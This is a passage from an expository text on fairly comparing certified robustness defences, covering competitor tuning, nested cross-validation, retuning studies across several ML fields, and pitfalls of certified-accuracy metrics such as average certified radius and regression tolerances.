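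A small validation set can also lead the author to pick the wrong setting, which under-tunes the competitor slightly if its true score falls by a point or two. Cross-validation within the training data makes the choice more reliable, but the final score is still measured on 293 houses. If two defences disagree on 20% of those houses, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.6 points. The author could therefore easily miss a true lead of less than about five points, however they chose the settings.

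Nested cross-validation reduces this noise by letting every house serve as a test case once. On Ames, it could work as follows:

1. Combine the training and test houses and divide all 2,930 into ten groups of 293.
2. Set one group aside and run the whole search on the other 2,637 houses, using five-fold cross-validation to compare settings.
3. Retrain with the best setting on all 2,637 houses and score the result on the group set aside.
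4. Repeat this for each of the ten groups and combine the scores.

Each house is tested with settings chosen without using that house, so the combined score has no selection bias. The score is calculated from 2,930 houses instead of 293, which lowers the standard error at 60% accuracy from 2.9 points to about 0.9. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because the ten models share most of their training data.

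Tuning the competitor takes computing time. The table gives estimates for a search over 33 settings for RA (11 values of e and three learning rates), based on the 0.38 seconds that Hammoudeh and Lowd needed to certify one Ames prediction. The last column gives the time with the shortcut of using only 1,000 partial copies per prediction during the search.

| Procedure | Models trained | Test houses | Certification time | With fewer copies during the search |
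|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validation set | 34 | 293 | 1.9 hours | 3 minutes |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 166 | 293 | 9.2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Nested cross-validation | 1,660 | 2,930 | 92 hours | 1.2 hours |

Training 1,660 linear models on fewer than 3,000 rows is also feasible on an ordinary computer, so nested cross-validation is both most useful and easiest to run on small datasets. The same number of trials for FPA with 21 groups would require training 34,860 small models, though certifying the predictions would take only about five minutes. Training would take much more computation if RA used a neural network.

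The scores would no longer be comparable with those published for the original 293 test houses, so the author would have to rerun every method. The search may also choose a different e in each of the ten rounds, in which case the result describes the procedure of searching for e and using the value found, rather than any single value of e.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study language models whose developers search for the best prompt or program on benchmark questions. They argue that the right thing to measure is how well the result of such a search will do on new questions, since that is what a user wants to know. The winner's score on the benchmark questions only shows which candidate happened to look best on them. Zhang and colleagues call the gap between that score and performance on new questions the winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking.

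Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SIREN, takes less compute than nested cross-validation because it doesn't repeat the search or retrain anything. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and randomly splits a set of questions that the search has not used into two parts. It uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, then averages the results over many splits. In experiments with eleven open models on a benchmark of difficult questions, they found that the winner's score could be too optimistic and that reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

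An author could apply the same idea to RA on Ames by training one model for each of the 11 values of e and splitting the 293 test houses repeatedly. This would avoid most of the selection bias with almost no extra computation, provided the test houses were not used to choose the learning rate.

SIREN gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its score between 0 and 1 and τ is 1 in the main experiments. If one value of e certifies 60% of the houses and another 50%, their weights are 52.5% and 47.5%. The combined score is then about 55%, which under-reports RA by almost five points. With τ = 0.01, nearly all the weight goes to the better setting, which is fairer to a competitor whose users would pick the best value. However, SIREN's confidence intervals may become less reliable as τ approaches zero, because the theory behind them relies on smooth weights.

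## Does tuning the competitor change which method wins?

*Expressive Losses* retuned SABR on TinyImageNet, and its own best new method stayed in first place but lost about nine tenths of its lead. Other researchers have rerun whole groups of methods to see which published leads survive when every method is tuned. Small leads often disappear or reverse, while large ones usually shrink but survive. These studies don't show how common these changes are in the literature as a whole, because researchers mostly retune methods they already doubt.

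### Certified training under one set of rules

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reran six methods of certified training. The simplest, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range of possible inputs through the network instead of a single input. For example, suppose a network computes 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), and an attacker can set each input anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the maximum between 0 and 2, and the output between 0 and 2, so no attack of this size can make the output negative.

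In a real network, the computed ranges grow wider than the true ones with each layer. IBP therefore trains the network against attacks that cannot happen, which lowers its accuracy. The other five methods try to reduce this pessimism:

- CROWN-IBP computes tighter bounds for the last layer.
- SABR applies IBP only to a small region around a likely attack.
- TAPS uses ranges in the first part of the network and simulated attacks in the rest.
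- STAPS combines SABR and TAPS.
- MTL-IBP trains on a weighted mix of the IBP loss and the loss on attacked images.

Earlier papers had usually copied their competitors' published scores, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. Each published score was also the best of three training runs. Mao and colleagues gave all six methods the same seven-layer network and the same verifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For each method, they tuned the penalty on large weights, the emphasis on robustness in training, and some method-specific settings. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network using averages over a batch of images.

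Each cell in the table shows certified accuracy in percent, first the published score and then the average of three retuned runs.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 → 98.25 | 93.10 → 93.82 | 52.85 → 55.32 | 34.97 → 34.99 | 17.87 → 19.87 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 → 98.17 | 92.98 → 93.84 | 53.97 → 56.69 | 33.38 → 32.49 | 17.93 → 21.69 |
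| SABR | 98.22 → 98.42 | 93.40 → 93.64 | 62.84 → 63.62 | 35.13 → 34.97 | 20.46 → 21.14 |
| TAPS | 98.39 → 98.50 | 93.62 → 93.90 | 61.56 → 61.37 | 35.10 → 34.89 | 20.82 → 21.54 |
| STAPS | 98.37 → 98.38 | 93.51 → 93.60 | 62.98 → 63.96 | 34.65 → 35.32 | 22.16 → 22.03 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 → 98.31 | 93.62 → 93.82 | 63.24 → 64.00 | 35.44 → 35.23 | 26.09 → 27.49 |

After retuning, MTL-IBP still led IBP by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 at the smaller attack size (8.7 points, down from 10.4) and on TinyImageNet (7.6, down from 8.2). The other three leads over IBP were only about half a point before retuning. TAPS's lead on MNIST fell from 0.44 to 0.25 points at the smaller attack size and from 0.52 to 0.08 at the larger one, and MTL-IBP's lead on CIFAR-10 at the larger attack size fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The leads of 0.08 and 0.24 are only about as large as the standard error from averaging three runs,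 so they may be noise.

The six methods form 15 pairs in each column, or 75 in all. Retuning reversed the order in 18 of them. Reversals were much more common when the published gap was small, with 16 of the 45 pairs less than one point apart changing places, compared with two of the 30 pairs further apart. Those two reversals were both on TinyImageNet, where CROWN-IBP had trailed SABR by 2.5 points and TAPS by 2.9 but finished slightly ahead of both after retuning. The pairs overlap, since each method appears in five of them per column, so these counts are only a rough guide.

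Better tuning could easily remove the gap between RA and FPA on Ames, which depends on two or three houses. On Weather, RA needs 14 points to match FPA's median, far more than any method in the table gained. However, Mao and colleagues tested neither defence, and RA had been tuned much less on tabular data than most certified training methods had been for their published scores. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons of randomized smoothing methods have similar problems, because the methods also differ in networks, training and noise, but they leave that test to future work.

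### How much of the change came from tuning

Some of the gains come from better code rather than tuning. Mao and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the two effects, because their corrected code allows settings that the old code did not. In their one example, IBP on MNIST at the larger attack size, the published score was 93.10%. The same settings in the new code gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so tuning accounts for most of the gain in this case.

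The code can matter much more in other cases. With a smaller, five-layer network, Mao and colleagues ran identical settings in their own code and in the code from *Expressive Losses*. IBP reached 92.88% certified accuracy in their code and 81.81% in the other, while MTL-IBP reached 92.49% and 91.45%. They had chosen the settings using their own code, which favours it. Still, an author who runs a competitor in unfamiliar code could lose several points even with good settings.

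Some of the gains also came with lower ordinary accuracy, because Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller attack size, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy in their main results was 3.1 points above the published score, but its ordinary accuracy was 3.9 points lower. Certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 main results, and ordinary accuracy fell in 12 of those 26. Giving both scores equal weight might have led to different settings and a different ranking of the methods.

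Mao and colleagues used one random seed throughout, and their main results are on average 0.13 points higher than the three-run averages in the table. The difference is probably selection bias from tuning with that seed. They certified on the images that earlier papers used for evaluation and mention no separate set for tuning. The bias is too small to affect the eight-point leads, but it is larger than TAPS's remaining lead of 0.08 points.

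### A competitor that stayed under-tuned

*CTBENCH* probably still under-tunes SABR on TinyImageNet. SABR's main setting is the size of its small region as a fraction of the full attack range. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published values. They tried only larger ones, and did so when far more predictions withstood attacks than the verifier could certify. On TinyImageNet, they kept the published value of 0.4.

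SABR had reached 25.85% with the value of 0.01 from *Expressive Losses*, but its retuned average is 21.14%. MTL-IBP leads the retuned average by 6.4 points but the earlier score by only 1.6. The two papers used different code and verifiers, so the exact gap is uncertain, but most of MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in the table seems to come from this one setting.

This does not affect MTL-IBP's lead over IBP, which has no such setting. But it shows that a study meant to correct poor tuning can still tune a method poorly. Mao and colleagues had no new training method to promote, and they tuned every method more carefully than many earlier papers had. But the range they searched for SABR extended only upward from the published value, which left its result several points below what it could reach.

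### Adversarial training and when to stop it

Adversarial training provides no certificates, so researchers measure robustness by attacking the trained model. By 2020, researchers had reported that many variants improved on the basic version. The best known was TRADES, which balances errors on ordinary images against errors on attacked ones. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the basic version could match nearly all of these variants if training stopped at the right time.

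On CIFAR-10, the basic version made its fewest errors on attacked test images soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Those errors then increased, even as it continued to improve on the training images. TRADES followed the same pattern, but its inventors had stopped training early. The table gives the share of test images that each model got wrong under attack.

| Method | At the end of training | At the best point during training |
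|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 51.4% | 43.2% |
| TRADES | 50.6% | 44.1% |

TRADES leads basic adversarial training by more than seven points when only TRADES stops early. The two differ by less than one point when both stop early or both run to the end. When Rice and colleagues used the same network and attack settings as the TRADES paper, basic adversarial training had an error of 42.3%, slightly below the 43.4% that the paper had reported for TRADES.

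The researchers had used the test images to pick the best stopping points in the table, so they also tried choosing when to stop with 1,000 held-out training images. With a smaller network, this gave an error of 46.9%, against 46.7% with the test images. Choosing on test data therefore lowered the error by only 0.2 points, while training the baseline to the end raised its error by about eight points.

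One newer method, adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, kept a clear lead over early stopping alone. It reduced the error to 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for early stopping on the same small network. The other remedies for overfitting that Rice and colleagues tried, such as blending pairs of training images, reduced the error by at most a few tenths of a point when combined with early stopping. The extra images gave the model new information that it could not get from better tuning of the baseline.

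TRADES then regained some of its standing. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the published settings of 21 methods on CIFAR-10. Training ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, and weight decay varied by a factor of five. They found that a slightly different weight decay alone could lower accuracy under attack by more than seven points, which could outweigh the benefit of a new method.

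When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better basic settings, it reached the best score at the time on AutoAttack, a benchmark that combines four attacks. This is weaker evidence than a comparison that retunes every method, because the benchmark ranks models as their inventors trained them. But it shows that poor settings can also make a good newer method look no better than the baseline.

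Some settings appear to help only because the test attack is weak, a problem that certified scores avoid. Pang and colleagues tried a variant that uses gentler attacks early in training. It raised ordinary accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5% and lowered accuracy by only about one point under a standard ten-step attack, but by nearly two under AutoAttack.

### Metric learning

Similar studies exist in fields unrelated to attacks. In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together, for example so that a search can find other photographs of the same bird species. Papers from the four years before 2020 often claimed to more than double the accuracy of older methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) concluded in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* that the real gains were marginal.

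One reason was that papers compared methods built on different networks. Before any metric learning, the top search result was a matching bird in 41.1% of searches with GoogleNet, a standard network, and in 48.7% with the newer ResNet50. One widely cited paper used ResNet50 for its own method but compared it with methods that had used GoogleNet. Another gained about two points from a detail that was in its code but not in the paper. Most papers also had no validation data and chose their settings by test accuracy.

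Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and training images. They tuned each method's settings by Bayesian optimisation, scoring them with cross-validation, and most methods then performed about equally well. They cite similar critiques in image classification, recommender systems and several other fields.

### Optimizers for language models

More recent evidence comes from language models, where the usual optimizer is AdamW. Papers proposing alternatives have typically claimed to reach the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speed by how much text each optimizer needed to reach a given error. If AdamW needs 13 billion words and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

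The paper first showed how weak the usual baseline was. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. That speedup is as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

Wen and colleagues then tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping each change that clearly helped, and repeating until no change did. The best values differed widely, even between similar optimizers. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, so giving both the same value would have put one at a disadvantage.

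After tuning, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Three of them, Muon, Soap and Kron, were still about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to about half a billion parameters. For the largest models, Wen and colleagues tested only a few optimizers, with settings extrapolated from the smaller models. On these models, Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon's average score on ten other benchmarks was slightly lower (66.98 against 67.15).

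Soap's inventors tuned AdamW separately for their own comparison and claimed a speedup of 1.4 times. Wen and colleagues note that this was among the published claims closest to what they measured. This is only one case, but it suggests that readers can trust a reported lead more when the author has tuned the baseline.

Even careful retuning studies can disagree. In a benchmark published at about the same time as Wen and colleagues' study, Semenov and colleagues found that the optimizer Mars beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text processed before each update. Semenov and colleagues used much smaller batches in their most extensively tuned experiments, which probably favoured Mars because Mars averages out noise between batches. Both rankings may be correct, but only for certain training conditions.

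### Variants of LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a trained language model to a new task by training relatively few numbers. It keeps a large weight matrix W fixed, adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, and trains only those two. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B and A have a width of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Many papers have proposed improvements, such as PiSSA, which sets the initial values of B and A using the most important components of W.

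In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results with a fixed learning rate. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, using up to 16 learning rates for each. The table shows a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems at some of these rates.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% |
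| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% |
| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% |
| 0.002 | 13.33% | 9.57% |

PiSSA is better by 4.6 points when both methods use a learning rate of 0.00002, but worse by 3.8 points when both use 0.002. Each method reaches between 20% and 21% at its own best rate. The remaining difference of 0.2 points is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was almost 0.8 points for both methods.

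The best learning rates differ because the two methods start at points where the error surface has different curvature. Near a minimum, the error in the steepest direction is roughly λx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x, which is closer to zero only if η is below 2/λ, so ten times the curvature makes this limit ten times lower. In one of the models tested, PiSSA's starting point had about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower.

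In the main comparisons, the methods' best scores were within two points of each other. A few variants kept small advantages in particular cases. For example, DoRA beat plain LoRA by up to 1.1 points when B and A were very narrow. Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA-One, but they name it as a possible exception because its inventors had tried many learning rates and still reported a gain of about two points.

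*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 tasks, including image classification. With suitable settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants, and the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. The two studies test many of the same variants, so they confirm each other's measurements but provide little evidence about methods outside this field.

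Such a study may also find a tie when one method is actually better. With only three runs and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues could easily have missed a true lead of one point in any single comparison, although a large lead is unlikely because they found ties across several models and tasks.

### Why these studies do not give a rate

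Retuning studies may overstate how often published improvements come from weak baselines, because researchers rarely choose methods to retune at random. Lee and colleagues began with doubts about how earlier papers had tuned LoRA, and Mao and colleagues and Wen and colleagues had similar reasons. A study that confirms the published ranking is also less newsworthy, so researchers may never write it up.

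This selection can greatly inflate the reported reversal rate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 published wins would reverse if the competitor were properly tuned, and that researchers retune the competitor in 10% of these but in only 2% of the other 800, because the unsound wins look more suspicious. They would find 20 wins that reverse and 16 that hold. The retuning studies would then report reversals in 56% of cases, although the true rate is 20%.

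Which methods researchers choose to retune can also hide reversals. They prefer well-known methods with working code, and the inventors of those methods may have been more careful than average. Papers without code, or with methods that few people use, are hardly ever checked this way.

The objection is weaker when a study covers almost all of a field. Mao and colleagues included most of the leading IBP-based methods, whether or not they suspected a particular one, so 18 reversals in 75 pairs is a reasonable estimate for that group. We can't infer the rate for voting defences such as RA and FPA from it. The finding that 46 of 64 LoRA papers used a fixed learning rate also comes from a broad sample, mostly from major conferences and journals. But it measures how often authors skipped tuning, and some of their methods may still have won against a tuned competitor.

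A better estimate would need a random sample from a defined set of papers, such as every paper at three large conferences over five years that claims a certified defence beats an older one. Researchers would fix the search ranges and define what counts as a reversal before running anything. They would tune both methods in each paper, preferably on separate validation data, and publish every result, including the cases where they could not get the code to work. They should also record the size of each published lead, since small leads reverse more often.

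A sample of 50 papers would be enough to show whether reversals are rare or common. If the true rate of reversals is 25%, a sample of that size would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 37%. With 200 papers, the interval would be about 19% to 31%.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Mao and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one graphics card to train MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at the smaller attack size, and another 75 to certify 10,000 images. Certifying only 1,000 images during the search would reduce each trial to about 17.5 hours. Ten trials for each of two methods, followed by a full certification of both winners, would take about 500 hours per paper. For 50 papers, that is nearly three years on one card, or three weeks on 50 cards.

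## Which certified score to compare, in classification and in regression

A competitor's best setting depends on the score used to compare it. The table shows RA with the improved certificate on Weather at three values of e, the number of visible features. The certified accuracies and medians come from Hammoudeh and Lowd. The last column is the mean certificate, which follows from their figures if wrong predictions count as zero.

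| e | Certified accuracy at size 0 | At size 1 | At size 4 | Median certificate | Mean certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.6% | 47.3% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 65.9% | 56.7% | 3.9% | 1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 47.3% | 44.9% | 36.2% | −∞ | more than 3.0 |

Each setting is best on at least one score. Lowering e from 20 to 6 reduces ordinary accuracy by 18.6 points, but RA then certifies nine times as many predictions at attack size 4. The median does not reflect this gain because it is minus infinity at e = 6.

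An author who chooses the score after seeing the results can pick the one that favours the new method. Tuning for one score and reporting another can also make a method look weaker than it is. The headline setting for RA on Weather, e = 45, has the highest accuracy among the settings with a median of 1. But its certificates never exceed 1, so it scores zero at attack size 2, where RA with e = 16 certifies 46.2% of the cases.

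### The certified accuracy envelope

An author who doesn't want to commit to one attack size can tune for each size separately. The certified accuracy envelope is the highest certified accuracy that any of the settings reached at each size. Hammoudeh and Lowd computed envelopes from ten settings per defence on each dataset. The table gives some of their results in percent, with the best number of models (for FPA) or visible features (for RA) in brackets.

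| Attack size | Weather, FPA | Weather, RA | Ames, FPA | Ames, RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.3 (5) | 76.6 (50) | 84.6 (5) | 67.2 (60) |
| 1 | 77.4 (5) | 56.7 (20) | 72.0 (5) | 59.7 (50 or 60) |
| 2 | 68.2 (15) | 46.2 (16) | 58.7 (11) | 49.5 (40) |
| 4 | 50.0 (21) | 36.2 (6) | 43.7 (25) | 37.5 (20) |
| 6 | 38.8 (45) | 29.5 (6) | 34.5 (41) | 32.8 (5 or 15) |
| 8 | 31.3 (45) | 26.3 (3) | 31.7 (101) | 32.4 (5) |
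| 10 | 22.9 (45) | 24.0 (3) | 31.4 (101) | 32.1 (5) |

FPA's largest lead on Weather is 21.9 points, at attack size 2. Its largest lead on Ames is 17.4 points, but this is a lead in ordinary accuracy, at attack size 0. At attack sizes above 0, FPA leads on Ames by at most 12.3 points, or 36 houses. On the image datasets, FPA with the run-off leads at every attack size, by up to 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 on MNIST.

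An envelope depends on the range of settings tried, as any other search does. For Ames, the largest e tried is 60 of 352 features. With all 352 visible, RA would be an ordinary linear model, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's linear model, trained on all features, predicted 89.3% of the prices correctly. A wider range could therefore remove the 17.4-point lead at size 0, but it would add nothing at the larger sizes.

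The range of numbers of models tested also matters for RA's lead at size 10 on Weather. FPA was tested with 45 models and with 127, but nothing in between, and its certified accuracy at size 10 was still rising, from 17.2% with 35 models to 22.9% with 45. An ensemble of 51 or 61 models might well have overtaken RA's 24.0%.

RA's lead at size 10 means little. A predictor that always answers with the median of the training targets ignores its input, so no change to the features can affect it, and every correct answer has a certificate covering all the features. This constant predictor is certifiably correct for 21.9% of the Weather cases and 31.4% of the Ames houses at every attack size. At size 10 on Ames, RA certifies 94 houses, while FPA and the constant predictor each certify 92. RA's model sees only five features at a time, so it can do little more than guess a typical price.

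A constant predictor, which always names the same class, is correct on 10% of CIFAR-10 images. RA's envelope has fallen below that, to 8.5%, at 117 altered pixels, while FPA still certifies 12.6% at 130. Plotting the constant predictor next to the envelopes shows readers where a method stops being useful.

No single ensemble achieves an envelope. FPA's points at sizes 0 and 1 on Weather come from an ensemble of five models, which cannot certify anything beyond size 2. Someone who deploys the defence has to choose one ensemble and accept its scores at every size. Each point is also the best of ten test scores, so it has some selection bias.

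A stronger test is whether one setting of the new method, which someone could deploy, beats the competitor's whole envelope, which can use a different setting at each attack size. On Weather, FPA with 41 models beats RA's envelope at every size from 1 to 9, though at size 1 it leads by only 0.2 points (56.8% against 56.7%). Its ordinary accuracy is 60.2%, well below the 76.6% that RA reaches with e = 50. On Ames, FPA with 21 models beats RA's envelope at sizes 1 to 4.

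### Choosing a setting for each input

An envelope uses one setting for the whole test set at each attack size. Choosing a separate setting for each input, by keeping whichever gives the largest certificate, can make the certificates false.

For example, suppose a defender runs RA on a two-class task with 128 features, using both e = 20 and e = 6, and returns the prediction with the larger certificate.

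| | Vote with e = 20 | Certificate | Vote with e = 6 | Certificate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 80% for A | 2 | 54% for B | 0 | A |
| One feature altered | 64.4% for A | 0 | 58.7% for B | 1 | B |

One altered feature appears in 15.6% of the copies with e = 20 and 4.7% of those with e = 6, so it can shift each vote by that share. One alteration changes the answer from A to B, although the defender had reported a certificate of 2. The proof for e = 20 still holds, since that vote still favours A, but it does not cover the rule that chooses between the two votes, and the attacker can change that choice.

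Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) found this error in published work on randomized smoothing. The formula of Cohen and colleagues assumes that the original image and the attacked one receive the same amount of noise. Three groups optimised the noise level for each test image but still used the formula. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that those results are not trustworthy, and note that one group later acknowledged the problem.

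Their worst case is a classifier that answers B inside a ball around the image and A outside it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions, random noise of a given level almost always has nearly the same length. At noise level 0.5, the length is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the ball has a radius of 26.6, 99.9% of the noisy copies land outside it and get the answer A. The usual formula then certifies the image up to a distance of about 1.5.

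At noise level 0.47, the typical length is only 26.1, so about 96% of the copies land inside the ball and get the answer B. If the rule assigns 0.5 to the original image and 0.47 to an almost identical one, the prediction changes even though the attacker has barely moved the image. Súkeník and colleagues calculate that for such an image, no certificate is possible against a neighbour whose noise level is below 95.3% of the original.

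They also give a valid method, which changes the noise level only slowly from one image to the next and computes each certificate for the most harmful noise level its rule could assign at that distance from the image. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method improved on constant noise at levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.5. Numerical problems prevented them from using it on ImageNet.

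Keeping the best of several probabilistic certificates weakens the guarantee, even when the model stays fixed. Suppose an author certifies one prediction ten times, with fresh random copies and perhaps a different number of them each time, and keeps the largest certificate. Each certificate may be false with probability α, so the chance that at least one is false can reach 10α. A false certificate is one that is too large, so keeping the largest also favours the false ones. With α = 0.0001, RA may issue about 53 false certificates on the 531,720 Weather cases, and ten attempts per case could raise this to about 530.

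The remedy is to divide α by the number of attempts, here to 0.00001 each, so that the total chance of an error stays at 0.0001. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) does the same when its certificate depends on two estimated quantities, allowing an error probability of α/2 for each. If 80% of 100,000 copies agree, the division reduces the lower limit on the true share only slightly, from about 79.5% to 79.46%. An author who tries several values of e on one input must also divide α, but this does not fix the rule that chooses among them.

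### Averages that reward the easy cases

Research on randomized smoothing often summarises a method by its average certified radius (ACR), where the radius is the largest distance a certificate covers and wrong predictions count as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using ACR. Of the 13 papers it reviewed from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim solely on ACR, and their certified accuracy was not better at every radius.

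In smoothing, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level, p is the share of noisy copies that get the most common prediction, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. The radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. A classifier that always predicts the same class has p = 1 on every image, so its average certified radius (ACR) can be made arbitrarily high by sampling enough noisy copies.

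Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The first always names the same class and is right half the time. The second is right on every case, with 90% of the noisy copies agreeing.

| Copies per prediction | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, always correct with 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
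| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. At the usual 100,000 copies, it scores about 1.9, while the other classifier cannot exceed 1.28.

The same formula makes ACR depend mostly on easy images. When σ = 1, raising the agreement on one image from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.7 to its radius, as much as raising it from zero to 76% on an image the model had misclassified. Raising it from 10% to 49% adds nothing.

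To test whether this bias could explain recent progress, Sun and colleagues started from the simplest training method, which only adds noise to the training images. They discarded the images that were still hard for the model partway through training, trained on the easiest ones more often, and searched for noise that still caused errors on easy images. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, where they discarded 20% of the training images. CAT-RS is the earlier method with the highest ACR.

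| Method | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Training on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Training on easy images gave the highest ACR and the lowest ordinary accuracy. At σ = 1, it did so after discarding 42% of the images. On ImageNet, a similar method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's ACR gain over simple noise training.

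Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If everyone uses the same number of copies and the same α, they recommend reporting an envelope, the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. This avoids giving a constant classifier an infinite score, but it penalises a focus on easy cases less than one might expect. In their own CIFAR-10 results, the method that discards hard images has the highest envelope at every radius listed except zero, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. That helps anyone who needs certificates at a known radius. The envelope doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy the method loses, so an author should also report complete curves for a few individual settings.

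Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated from about 100,000 copies per image, for comparisons where the number of copies may vary. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for fewer copies without running the model. For example, with 100 copies and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 requires p of at least 0.81. Their model reaches that on 31.6% of the images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% for the full number of copies.

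The same idea would work for RA if authors published the share of copies that vote for each answer. These shares are comparable only between models with the same e. A typical share is higher at e = 50 than at e = 6, but one altered feature also reaches far more of the copies.

Averaging is even more misleading when certificates count features. On Weather, the constant predictor, which ignores the weather data, has a certificate of 128 for the 21.9% of cases it gets right, so its mean certificate is 28.0. This is almost eight times the mean of 3.6 for FPA with 21 models, the defence with the best median.

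### The tolerance in regression

The dataset determines which answers are correct in classification, but in regression the researchers decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct (here within 3°C for Weather and 15% for Ames), and that choice affects every score.

A wider tolerance never lowers a certificate, but it can change which method wins. Suppose the true temperature is 15°C and two ensembles of five models give these estimates:

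- Ensemble A: 17.5, 17.5, 17.5, 17.5 and 17.5
- Ensemble B: 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19

With a tolerance of 2°C, ensemble A's prediction is wrong and ensemble B has a certificate of 1. With 3°C, all of A's estimates are within bounds, so its certificate is 2, while B's is still 1. Loosening the tolerance therefore shifts the advantage from the ensemble with the better median to the one whose members agree.

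With a loose enough tolerance, even the median certificate stops being useful. The test temperatures in Weather have a mean of 14.9°C and a standard deviation of 10.3°C. If they are roughly normally distributed, a constant prediction near the mean is within 7°C of the truth about half the time. Its median certificate would be 128 features, and no real defence could match it. With a tolerance of 3°C, the constant predictor is right too rarely for its median to be finite.

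Whether the tolerance is a fixed amount or a percentage also matters. A 15% tolerance allows an error of $15,000 on a $100,000 house and $60,000 on a $400,000 one. A fixed tolerance of $25,000 would make the test easier on cheap houses and harder on expensive ones, so a method that does well on expensive houses would do worse in the comparison. An author should choose the tolerance before tuning, preferably based on what a user of the predictions needs, and repeat the comparison with a narrower and a wider one. If the author has saved the individual estimates, this requires only a recount, with no new training or model runs.

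### Scaling and model types

RA needs a way to mark hidden features, so Hammoudeh and Lowd rescaled each of its input columns to run from 0 to 1. This scaling is sensitive to extreme values. If one house has a plot of 200,000 square feet and most have under 12,000, most of that column falls between 0 and 0.06. A linear model can compensate with a large weight, but training in small steps may be slow to reach it. Decision trees are unaffected because they use only the order of the values. Rescaling is therefore another part of tuning the competitor, and an author could try another method, such as replacing values with their ranks.

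The certificates do not depend on the scale, because FPA and RA count altered features regardless of how much each one changes. They do depend on how the author encodes the table. If a single neighbourhood column becomes a yes-or-no column for each neighbourhood, moving a house to another neighbourhood alters two features instead of one. Both methods must use the same columns for a certificate of 2 to mean the same thing for each.

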